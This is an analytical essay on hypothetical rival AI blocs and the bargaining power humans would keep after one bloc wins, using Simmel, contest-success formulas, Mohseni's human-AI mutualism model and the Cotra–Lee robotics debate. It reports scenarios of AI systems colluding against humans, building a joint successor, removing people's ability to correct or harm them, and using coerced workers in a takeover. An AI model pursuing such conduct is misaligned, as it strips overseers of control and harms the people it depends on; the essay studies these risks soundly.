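# Which human services rival AI blocs would still need after one side wins

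## Rival AI blocs and what humans could offer them

An AI bloc is a group of AI systems, with or without human members, that acts together against a rival group. Some writers on the future of AI see an opportunity for ordinary people if several such blocs grow powerful at about the same time. Each bloc would want allies, and people own and run most of what a bloc would need, so they might trade their help for safety or income. But once a bloc has beaten or joined its rival, it may have no further use for the people who helped it.

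AI blocs with goals of their own are hypothetical, and today's rivals in AI are companies and states. Evidence about how such blocs would treat human helpers is therefore indirect. It comes from formal models, forecasts, present AI markets and history.

### The hope of being courted

The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) argues that markets, democracy, science, courts and sports work because rivals compete in them, and he wants the same competition among AI systems. The most capable systems would have to exist as separate individuals and have a reason to expose each other's faults. Brin suggests rewarding them with computer memory, processor space or access to resources in the physical world. That assumes people still control the memory and processors, which is a large assumption if the systems are as capable as he expects.

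A page from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies, describes a gentler scenario in which a great variety of "mega minds", far more capable than humans, compete under civil rules and keep one another honest. In this scenario, humans sell nothing and are safe because the AIs watch each other.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel separated these two mechanisms more than a century ago in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*. His subject was the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for the third party who rejoices. Sometimes two strong parties hold each other in check, and the third, which can be quite passive, makes a gain that one of them would otherwise contest. Other times the strong parties compete for the third's support, and it can set terms for giving it.

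A weak ally can demand a surprising amount for its support. Simmel argues that a third party needs only enough strength to tip the balance. If one bloc has a strength of 100 and its rival 98, an ally with a strength of 3 decides which side is stronger, even though either bloc could easily crush that ally. Simmel's example is the small party in a divided parliament, which can demand harsh terms for its few votes.

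In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel argues that a weak party gains from a quarrel between its superiors only if it has some power that it can use with some freedom. A petty state that depends wholly on two powerful neighbors gets no such benefit, because each neighbor demands its full service and then blames it for whatever the other forced it to do. Rivalry between two AI blocs would therefore help people only if they could refuse at least one of the blocs.

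The same essay describes allies who agreed to help and got nothing. Around 1830, English laborers joined the reform party and the middle classes to win the vote, but according to Simmel, the resulting law enfranchised every class except the laborers. That is too sweeping, since the 1832 act also excluded all women, for example, but most working men did have to wait until 1867 or later. The laborers' support had mattered while the outcome was in doubt, but once the middle classes could vote, they had much less reason to keep pushing for reform.

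The timing problem could be worse with AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that humanity cannot trust AI systems to keep a bargain struck today, because their power will keep growing and they will be able to demand better terms later. He is writing about conflict between AI and humanity, not between AIs, but his argument also applies to any promise a bloc makes to human allies. The allies provide their help early, when it is scarce, but the bloc doesn't have to keep its promise until later, when it is stronger and they are not.

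### Who gives the orders

The services a bloc would need from humans depend largely on whether people are in charge of it. In a human-led bloc, a state or company uses AI systems to pursue its own aims. In an autonomous bloc, the AI systems pursue goals of their own, and any human members are helpers or partners.

Human-led blocs would extend what already exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI as a matter of national security and uses nuclear strategy as a precedent. It warns that destabilizing advances could upset the balance of power between states and raise the odds of a great-power war. An online essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that if engineers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, the likely result is artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) that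 follows human orders. The essay also argues that if nobody stops others from building it, many people will command such systems and whoever attacks first will probably win, which favors vicious owners over those who hope for peace.

Nothing in that story requires an AI to want anything. The question becomes how the winning people treat everyone else. That question is old, but these winners would need other people's work less than earlier rulers did. A nurse or a farmer outside the winning circle might be in much the same position as if an autonomous bloc had won, except that she could appeal to people who may share her laws or language, or be related to her.

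Autonomous blocs are more speculative. Goldstein assumes AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones, the ability to reason about what other agents will do, and roughly human-level power. Such systems could act as one very capable agent, as a swarm of identical copies, or as a union, corporation or government made up of different AIs. He also describes how separate systems might learn to act together. They could begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool resources for research, adopt rules for making joint decisions, and eventually set up police forces and taxes. Each step is conceivable, but Goldstein does not predict that they will happen.

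The distinction between the two kinds of bloc may blur in practice. A government could keep formal command of AI systems whose plans its officials no longer understand, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of bloc they were dealing with. This matters because outsiders can put little trust in a promise from officials who are not the ones deciding.

### Six things people could supply

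A bloc would most obviously want physical labor from people, such as a line crew to replace a failed transformer outside a data center. It would also want capital, which a pension fund might provide to build a chip factory, and data, such as a hospital network's thirty years of patient records. People also have legal standing, which lets them own property, make contracts and go to court. A company director, for example, can sign the lease on a warehouse and sue if the landlord breaks it.

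The other two, legitimacy and oversight, are harder to picture as things for sale. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a bloc has a right to rule or operate. A bloc would have it in a city where residents follow its rules without soldiers in the streets. Oversight means humans inspecting and correcting AI systems. For example, an inspection team might find a fault that a rival had planted in a bloc's software and fix it before the rival could use it.

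One objection applies to the whole list. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would almost never find that humans were the best solution to a problem. People would only slow it down if it were building a power plant, for example. In chess, a human and an AI together now play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a range of opinions, it could design many different AI minds and get more variety for less energy.

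If that is right, all six services eventually lose their value. But the argument concerns the most advanced AI systems, which have the time and equipment to build whatever they would rather use than people. A bloc still in a contest has to work with the power stations and repair crews that exist at the time. The page's chess example also favors machines, because winning at chess doesn't require any mining, shipping or welding.

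### How the rivalry could end

A contest between blocs could end in one side's defeat, a merger or settlement, or a lasting truce with no winner. Defeat and merger both leave a victorious coalition, meaning a group in control that no rival can challenge.

If one bloc defeats the other, it no longer needs allies against that rival and only wants services that are useful in their own right. Something similar happened around the Great Lakes in the 1760s. France had kept its alliances with the Native nations there partly through gifts of guns, clothing and other goods. After Britain took Canada, General Jeffery Amherst saw no more reason to pay for the nations' friendship, so he cut the gifts in 1761 and restricted sales of gunpowder. The war that broke out in 1763 had several causes, including these cuts. It made the British government change the policies that had provoked it, though it did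 not drive the British out. The nations were no longer needed as allies against a rival, but they kept some leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other side needs and cannot get elsewhere, or to harm it.

Victory might not stay complete, either. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* notes that alliances made for a fight often include members who could not work together in peacetime, and that the winning side often splits afterward. The Western powers and the Soviet Union did so after 1945. A similar split among victorious AIs would start a new contest, with new bidding for allies. Planning on such a split would be rash, since AI systems may have ways of binding themselves together that the wartime Allies lacked.

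If the blocs merge or settle, demand for allies ends just as surely as if one side wins, and perhaps with less warning. Goldstein's bargaining model gives a reason to think they might settle. He uses it for conflict between AI and humanity, but it applies to any two parties fighting over the same resources. Suppose the total stock of resources is worth 1, each bloc has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the stock. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each bloc. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4, which is possible because peace preserves the 0.2 that war would destroy. In this model, wars still happen when the parties disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

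Human support could affect the terms of such a settlement, because a bloc with more allies has a better chance of winning a war and so can demand a larger share. But once the blocs have settled, they no longer need that support for bargaining.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the idea that AI blocs would choose human allies. It proposes that rival AIs could make a settlement last by building a joint successor, a new AI whose values are a weighted sum of theirs, and handing it all their resources. Nobody has built such a successor, and the essay concedes that each party might try to sabotage it in that party's own favor. Brin (2026), though optimistic about rivalry, also has doubts about keeping AI systems apart. Brin believes they could split into independent units whenever they wished, but suspects that the hard part would be keeping those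 units separate so that they sincerely compete.

Rival AI blocs could reduce their human allies' bargaining power without merging. Simmel describes English trades that struck against each other over who had the right to do a job, shipbuilders against carpenters and masons against roofers. The employer lost money through the strikes, but he could threaten to give each trade's work to another. The proposed solution was a fixed wage for each kind of work, whoever did it. The trades would stay separate and he could still choose among them, but he could no longer use one to push down the other's pay. Similarly, if two AI blocs agreed on who gets which power plants and which territory, their human allies could lose the ability to play one bloc against the other, even if the blocs remained rivals in every other respect.

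If a truce lasts without a winner, each bloc still wants allies, because it has to worry that they might join the other side. Simmel thought tension was enough to create this demand, without open fighting. His example is England, which could support either side among the rival continental powers of early modern Europe. He added that this works only for a third party with considerable strength in reserve, since others soon stop respecting a force they never see. A truce is the best of these endings for people, but the income it brings them isn't permanent, because each bloc has years to build robots, train its own technicians and stop depending on anyone who might change sides.

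### Staying useful and staying paid

A service can raise a bloc's chance of winning (its contest value) or add to what a coalition can do with no rival left (its standing value). People who supply services to a bloc clearly want those services to have some standing value. But offering what a victorious coalition would still need is not enough, because a service can remain useful long after its supplier has stopped receiving anything in return.

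If the hospital network gives a bloc a copy of its patient records, the bloc can train medical systems on them for decades. The records may be worth more after the contest than during it, when the bloc had other priorities. The hospital network gets none of that later value unless it was paid for it at the handover or the bloc chooses to honor a promise. This is a one-off transfer, because the bloc keeps the records and the hospital network has nothing left to withhold. The essay on AIs allying against humans contains a similar case, used to make another point, in which a tribe that knows where the valuable resources lie offers to guide one of two colonizing nations to them. After the visitors have seen the place, they can return without a guide.

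Repair, by contrast, is a continuing service, one that the supplier must provide again each day. The transformer a crew fixed on Monday may fail again on Thursday, and if the crew stays home the lights go out, so the crew can bargain again each day. The same people can supply both continuing services and one-off transfers. If the hospital network sends fresh records every week, and old ones soon go out of date, it can bargain by withholding new ones. If the repair crew trains the bloc's robots to do its job, it has made a one-off transfer, though it may not realize this.

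Even the crew's position gets worse when the rivalry ends. Simmel compares medieval vassals, who could hold land from several lords and swear loyalty to each, with unfree men, who could have only one master. Having several lords gave vassals security against any single one. While two blocs compete, a repair crew is in a similar position, since it can leave one bloc to work for the other. After a victory or merger, only one employer is left. That employer may need the crew as much as before, but it can get the crew's work with either wages or threats.

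## How to measure what a service is worth before and after victory

Economists who study contests have a formula that can quantify a service's contest value. The most useful tool for measuring its standing value is a recent model of bargaining between humans and AI.

### The price of tipping the balance

Contest value is the amount by which a service raises a bloc's chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth to that bloc. Calculating it requires a rule that turns the two sides' strength into a chance of victory. The usual rule comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study groups that spend money competing for a prize such as a government favor. In its simplest form, bloc A's chance of winning is

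p = A / (A + B)

where A and B are the resources that each side puts into the contest. A bloc with three-quarters of the total has a 75 percent chance.

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to bloc A, its chance of winning equals its share of total strength, and human help would add 10 units to that strength. If the blocs start at 100 each, the help raises A's chance from 50 percent to 110/210, or 52.4 percent. That gain is worth 23.8, so A should pay at most that much for the help. If A leads 180 to 20, the same help raises its chance only from 90 percent to 90.5 percent and is worth 4.8. With no rival, A wins with or without help, so the help's contest value is 0.

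The service loses four-fifths of its value while the rival is still fighting. People who want lasting terms from the leading bloc would therefore have to get them while the two sides are still close.

The same help is worth much more to the weaker bloc. Adding ten units to its 20 raises its chance of winning from 10 percent to 14.3 percent, which is worth 42.9. The leader's figure of 4.8 applies only if people who didn't help it would stay neutral. If they would join the rival instead, the leader has to compare 190 against 20 with 180 against 30, and keeping them is worth 47.6, the same as when the blocs are level. So on this formula, a threat to change sides could hold its value until very late in the contest. The leader might not believe the threat, though, since people who joined the weaker bloc would have a six-in-seven chance of ending up on the losing side.

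These numbers depend on the formula. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that under Tullock's rule a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. Peace can't last under this rule either, because if both sides are unarmed, the smallest force wins the whole prize. He proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two sides' resources:

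p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k sets how much a lead of a given size matters. The biggest gains come when a side moves from just behind its opponent to just ahead. With k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, the ten units of help are worth 98.7 when the blocs are level. When the blocs stand at 180 against 20, the help is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.8 to the weaker bloc, which is too far behind for it to matter much. Even the threat to change sides is then worth only 1.4.

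Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suited fights on open ground, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference rule suited fights with refuges, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, who survey the theory behind such formulas, report four ways to derive the ratio rule, so it is more than a convenient guess. But there is no recorded war between AI blocs to test either rule. Blocs with data centers in many countries and little knowledge of each other's strength seem closer to the second case. Under both rules, help from people who would otherwise stay neutral loses most of its value to the leader well before the end.

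The fall in value is steeper if votes decide the outcome. For example, two AI blocs might hold 45 votes each in a council and a group of humans 10, with more than half of the 100 votes needed to pass a proposal. Any two members make a majority, so the humans are as useful a partner as either bloc. The Shapley value measures this by having members join a coalition one at a time and calculating the share of all possible orders in which each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Three members can join in six orders. The second to join always completes the majority, and each member is second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of one third.

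If the votes change to 55, 35 and 10, the largest bloc wins alone in every order, and the humans' value is zero even though they have as many votes as before. Between these two cases, the value falls in two steps. The humans still have one third at 49, 41 and 10, but one sixth at 50, 40 and 10, and nothing at 51, 39 and 10.

### What a coalition would pay with no rival left

A service's contest value is zero once the rival is gone, but the winning coalition may still need electricity and someone to repair the power lines. In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when an AI that needs human help would pay enough for it to leave humans better off than they were before AI. The model has one human party and one AI party, so it reasonably represents people facing a victorious coalition.

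The two parties divide a stock of resources of size 1. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Three other quantities decide whether both can gain:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without any human cooperation. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone. At θ = 1 it is self-sufficient, with mines, factories, power plants and robots that it can maintain and expand with no human work.
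- x̄ ("x-bar") is the smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get less than this, their help stops.
- x_h is the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. It can be small, because AI makes resources more productive. In the formula that Mohseni uses for computations, x_h = 0.2 means that resources in human hands have become five times as productive.

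Mohseni begins with an AI that has no care, meaning that it gives no weight to human welfare for its own sake. Such an AI pays only for what it gets. If it works alone, it keeps all the resources but produces only the fraction θ of what they could yield. If it makes a deal, it produces at the full rate but with only 1 − x of the resources. The deal is better for the AI when 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it would give humans is 1 − θ. Humans gain only if their share is above x_h, and their help continues only if the share is at least x̄. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

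θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where "max" means the larger of the two.

If x̄ = 0.1 and x_h = 0.2, the limit is 0.8. At θ = 0.7, the AI would give at most 0.3 of the resources, and any share between 0.2 and 0.3 leaves both sides better off. At θ = 0.85, it would give at most 0.15, which is below 0.2, so no share leaves both sides better off.

People would still be useful at θ = 0.85, because the AI would lose 15 percent of its output without them, and it could spare the 0.1 that keeps them working. They might even accept such an offer, though it would leave them poorer than before AI existed. By Mohseni's formula, a share of 0.15 gives humans about 83 percent of what they had then, which is better than refusing if refusing would lose them more than about a sixth of it.

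The AI's capability, written κ (kappa), does not appear in the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without human help, so the fraction of its output it will pay for that help stays the same. A very capable AI that depends on human power plants could be a better customer than a mediocre one with its own robots.

### The deal people would actually get

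The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. How the two sides split the gain depends on their bargaining power, which in this model includes patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans only enough to keep them working, or what they would have without a deal if that is more. With the numbers above, humans could get a share of 0.1 even if the AI depended on them completely.

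Mohseni tested how much this matters by solving the model for 16,384 parameter combinations. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but an AI with no care for humans agreed to one in only 36.8 percent. These figures depend on the chosen parameter ranges and aren't forecasts. In a separate illustration, in which the AI gains independence and bargaining power together, humans fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 0.34. A better deal remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but humans no longer have the bargaining power to get it.

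Humans have a second source of leverage if they can do damage. Let γ (gamma) be the loss they could inflict on the AI if talks failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help. At θ = 0.85 and γ = 0.1, an AI that refused a deal would end up with 0.75 instead of 0.85. It would then give humans up to 0.25 to avoid a conflict, which is more than the 0.2 they need.

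This is a payment for peace. The AI would be better off if the humans weren't there, so it has a reason to remove their ability to hurt it. The Native nations around the Great Lakes were in a somewhat similar position in 1763, when Britain no longer needed them as allies but found a war with them expensive. This leverage shrinks if the AI grows while the damage people can do stays the same. If the AI's capability rose tenfold, the same damage would be a γ of only 0.01, and the AI would pay at most 0.16.

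Competition among AIs gets people the full value of their help, but it can't make that help more valuable. Suppose several AIs want human help and only one can have it. Each will raise its offer until winning is no better than going without, which happens at a share of 1 − θ. The bidding stops at 0.3 when θ = 0.7 and at 0.15 when θ = 0.85. At θ = 1 nobody bids, however many AIs there are. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might bargain as a single buyer.

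In the model, an AI that loses the bidding only misses out on human help. A bloc at war that lost the bidding would also face a rival that had that help, so it could rationally offer more than 1 − θ. The amount above 1 − θ is contest value. People paid at this higher rate would see their income drop to 1 − θ or less when the rival disappeared, even if they did the same work.

Competition among humans can take away the rest of their gain from a deal. Suppose a coalition needs its transformers repaired, and either of two identical crews could do the whole job. If one crew asks for more than it would have without a deal, the other can ask for slightly less and still gain. The crews undercut each other until the price leaves them no better off than having no deal. This happens even if the coalition would lose electricity without repairs, because it can do without either crew as long as it has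 the other.

To be paid what their work is worth, the crews would have to act as a chokepoint, an input that only one supplier or one united group of suppliers can provide. A union of all the crews might achieve this. Mohseni's proof also assumes that one group can meet the AI's whole demand. If the coalition needed every crew in the country at once, no spare crew could offer a lower price, and the crews could demand more even without a union.

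### Reasons to keep people who supply nothing

In this model, a self-sufficient coalition that people can't harm has no reason to pay them anything, though it might still leave them something because it cares about them. Mohseni writes the AI's degree of care as α (alpha), a number from 0 to 1. The AI gives a weight of α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own output.

Leaving humans the share x_h costs the AI κ × x_h of output. In return, humans get b_H, their level of welfare before AI, which is about 0.632 in the model's units. The AI will accept this only if its care is large enough to cover the cost:

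α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

With x_h = 0.2, the AI's care must be at least 0.76 when κ = 10 and at least 0.97 when κ = 100. Capability made no difference to what the AI would give in exchange for a service, but it makes a large difference here because a more capable AI could do more itself with every acre or megawatt it leaves to people, so it needs a stronger motive to leave them any. These figures are minimums, and they rise to about 0.84 and 0.98 if the AI also has all the bargaining power.

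The 0.97 figure depends on the units used to measure human welfare and AI output, as Mohseni points out, so it does not mean "97 percent benevolent." In any units, the required care approaches 1 as capability grows, provided the AI has insatiable goals, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps rising with its capability. When Mohseni solved the model for AIs with high independence, high bargaining power and a large ability to hurt humans, the median care required was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 when the value of the AI's goals did not grow with its capability.

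Economic growth could also reduce the resources needed to keep people. If resources in human hands became 50 times as productive, x_h would fall to 0.02, and an AI with κ = 100 would need no more care than the AI with κ = 10 did before. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it can continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good technology gets. Growth would also give an AI with no care for people no reason to keep them.

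A more hopeful argument doesn't depend on AIs caring about people or paying for their services. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes legal rights for AIs. In the comments, Barnett argues that once human labor no longer matters much, people would be easier to harm, but there would be less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a motive to fight them.

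People destroy wild animals without having anything against them, by clearing a forest, for example, and AIs might do the same to humans. Barnett gives three reasons why humans might fare better than animals. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, which animals can't. They might use technology to enhance their own abilities. And AIs might want a norm that protects less capable agents, because today's AIs could one day be the less capable ones. A victorious coalition that expected to control all later AIs would have less reason to want such a norm.

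In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes argues that norms of this kind would fail unless someone could enforce them, because AIs that didn't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. He adds that a negotiated settlement might amount to extortion, with terms that get worse as humans have less to offer. Barnett answers that even then people would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more. He expects something like a comfortable retirement for humans, though he says he hasn't fully defended this view.

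Mohseni restates Barnett's point as a claim about AIs with bounded goals, meaning goals that enough resources would satisfy. The preprint accepts much of this claim. People who care only about consumption would need few resources to be satisfied, and an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching what people have would leave them no worse off. But people may also want the power to correct the AI, and even an AI with limited wants would have to care about them to some degree to accept that. An AI could also make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials that both want.

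So the disagreement is largely about whether a coalition would satisfy all its wants before it used up the Earth's land and energy. Nobody knows what AI blocs would want, and it seems unwise to count on their wanting little. The comparison to hunter-gatherers is also flawed, because they can't build anything that threatens a modern state. People who had built one generation of AI might build another, and even a coalition with modest wants could worry about that.

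### The assumption that matters most

Mohseni explicitly assumes that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable; the mathematics doesn't derive this. The preprint also assumes that, as capability grows, AI gains bargaining power, conflict does more harm to humans, and the harm humans can do becomes small relative to what the AI produces. It further assumes that AI variants spread faster if they keep more resources, but this matters mainly for the results on monitoring AI systems.

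Most of the gloomy conclusions follow only if AI becomes more independent of people. Mohseni names two developments that would end the AI's dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. But the dependence could continue if new tasks for people keep appearing.

Capability and independence could grow at very different speeds. An AI might design better chips than any engineer and still be unable to get them made if the chip factory's staff stayed home. Better designs would raise κ but barely change θ. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are.

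Biology offers a small piece of evidence about what happens when dependence ends. Mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, have lived inside their much larger hosts for a very long time, and the hosts still need them. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired a chemical pathway that did the one job it still needed its mitochondria for, and then lost them. Unlike a cell, an AI coalition could choose to keep a partner it no longer needed.

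The model is also crude for comparing services, because it treats human help as all or nothing and uses a single number for everything from welding to legal signatures. In practice, a coalition would probably stop needing people one task at a time. It might stop needing human programmers years before it could do without electricians.

### Four questions to put to every service

One way to tell whether a service helps only against a rival is to imagine that the rival has gone and the service stops. If the coalition's output or security would fall, the service has standing value. Repairing electrical transformers passes this test, while jamming the rival's communications does not. Many services would be worth something with or without a rival, and for those it is more useful to ask how much of today's price depends on the rivalry.

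**Can AI replace it?** This question tests independence one service at a time. A laboratory demonstration doesn't show that a coalition could build and run enough machines to replace the people doing the work, and it would have little reason to do so if people charged less. But a low price doesn't protect people who can't live on it. A service that adds 5 percent to a coalition's output can't support people who need 20 percent of its resources, even if no machine ever learns to do it.

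If another human can supply the service, competition among suppliers can push the price down until they are no better off than with no deal. Suppliers can avoid this by uniting, as long as the bloc buying the service can't find or train people outside their group. The gains go only to those who control the chokepoint. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls computing does well long after everyone else has fallen behind.

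**Does the supplier have to renew the service?** Someone who sells a one-off transfer must collect the full price at the handover or rely on a promise. In a two-period version of the model, Mohseni finds that a promise which binds the AI later would benefit both sides, but its terms depend on who has the bargaining power at the time. People would therefore do best to settle the terms while they can still halt the AI's progress toward independence.

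## Physical labor

Every AI system runs on hardware that somebody has to build and maintain. People mine quartz, refine it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. They also run the power plants and repair the lines that carry electricity to data centers. AI blocs would still need people for this work after one side wins, until machines can do it.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee mentions jobs that are easy to forget, such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Automation also leaves work for people, such as carrying parts to a robot that can't walk, unloading a self-driving truck or working the night shift at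 a chip factory in case a machine breaks down.

### Work that ends with the contest

A soldier who defends a bridge against a rival's drones improves a bloc's chance of winning, and so does a saboteur who cuts the power to the rival's data center. Those jobs end once the rival is gone. The winning bloc might keep some soldiers as guards and police, since people may resist its rule. But human guards may sympathize with the people they are supposed to control, so the bloc would have a reason to use machines as soon as it had ones that could do the job.

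Some skills used in wartime work would still be useful after one side wins. A welder who builds drones during the contest could build wind turbines afterward, but whether she keeps her job depends on who else could do that work.

Many American women were in this position after the Second World War. Roughly 6.7 million additional women went to work during the war, which increased the female labor force by almost half, and many of them built aircraft or assembled munitions. Goldin (1991), in *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Employment*, used surveys from 1944 and 1951 to show that most of the wartime entrants left work after 1944 but before 1950. A Cato Institute history that cites Goldin gives the figure as more than half of the 2.7 million married women who had joined. Goldin's evidence covers mainly married women in a limited set of places, but the share of all American women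 in the labor force also fell almost to its prewar level by the spring of 1946.

The end of arms production explains only part of this. Many employers had policies of rehiring returning veterans, and industries that had traditionally favored men went back to hiring them. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant laid off many of its women and didn't recall them when it switched to peacetime production, even though it still had jobs that used similar skills. Other jobs open to these women paid much less than war work. Some women presumably wanted to leave, but large numbers kept applying for jobs or claimed unemployment benefits.

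The war did have some lasting effects. In *Shocking Labor Supply*, Goldin and Olivetti (2013) found that in places where more men had gone to war, married white women worked more in later years, mainly those in the better-educated half. Later research makes this harder to interpret, because women were not especially likely to do war work in the places that sent the most men. More than half of the married women who entered work in the 1940s and were still working at the end of the decade had started after the war, so peacetime hiring mattered more for this group than the war had.

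The women at Willow Run could still have done useful work, but their employer had veterans to do it instead. In an AI coalition, robots could replace human workers in the same way.

### When machines could do the rest

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether AI systems could carry on and multiply if a plague killed every human. She thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. These are personal judgments, and neither claims to have derived them from a model.

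They disagree most about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and Cotra suspects that the main problem is the poor AI controlling them. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and companies would only have to build more of them.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but they have trouble picking up a fragile object without dropping or crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot to copy it. Others reply that different sensors might work instead, much as radar and laser scanners help a self-driving car whose cameras are worse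 than human eyes.

Lee is at least as worried about robots' need for repair as about their hands. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If factories made 10,000 robots a year and each one broke down permanently after a week, only about 190 would be working at any time.

Cotra asks whether Lee would accept a forecast based on growing production if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. With 10,000 robots in the first year, production doubling every year and no robots wearing out, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. That fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots. But Lee doesn't think anyone has the right prototype yet, and he says reliability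 is much harder to predict than manufacturing. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and it was very hard to tell how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

His other example is Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. Six years ago they seemed to work well, and Lee wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects a mixture of engineering problems, maintenance and low profits.

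The Waymo case supports Cotra's view as much as Lee's, because she thinks self-driving cars also needed better AI. Starship is better evidence for Lee, because more intelligence might help a company design a longer-lasting wheel, but somebody still has to make and fit it.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, which workers have and textbooks leave out. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that the knowledge would then become data that the buyer keeps. Or the AI might be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job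 badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace the remaining workers in chip factories, since most routine tasks there are probably automated already and replacing those workers might not make a factory much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects that the obstacle is expertise that is hard to write down.

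Collier says a chip factory depends on thousands of less glamorous components, which nobody has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most such jobs at about the same time, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. She also considers a path that skips humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AI systems direct laboratory work and invent tiny, perhaps partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop.

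### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. An AI coalition could become much less dependent on people well before that number reached zero. Cotra describes a stage where AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

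Cotra thinks a few thousand such workers might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, though he says he doesn't know the exact number. In many jobs a robot could do 99 percent of the work but would still need a person nearby for the rest. If the coalition needs material from a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile. The coalition couldn't gather its workers in one place, because the mines, forests and cables are all over the world.

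The number of workers a coalition needs has a large effect on their bargaining power. A coalition that needed 50 million people at remote sites could hardly guard them all, so it would have to keep most of them reasonably willing to work. A thousand workers could live in one compound, which would be easier to guard. Cotra notes that if only thousands or hundreds of people were needed, a small group of volunteers or coerced people could be enough for an AI takeover.

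Even by Lee's numbers, the coalition would need only eighty million workers, about 1% of humanity. The other 99% would get nothing from its dependence on human labor unless those workers shared their pay or went on strike for everyone else.

### How fast robots could multiply

Cotra and Lee forecast when AI could stop needing people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how fast that change could happen. It divides the growth of physical production into three stages: human workers directed by AI, then robot factories that build more robot factories, and finally very small machines that build almost anything.

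During the first stage, demand for human labor would be high. AI could watch workers through their phones and advise them, and it could also reorganize factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that better individual work would double output, better organization would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. But the office workers would compete with existing manual workers for jobs, which would hold down wages. Good instructions would also narrow the gap between average workers and the best ones.

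Forethought estimates that in the second stage the number of robots could at first double in about a year, although it gives "a few years" in one passage. The world's robots last took six years to double in number. One calculation starts with American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half as much as its physical capital. If factories could copy themselves at that rate, they would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one.

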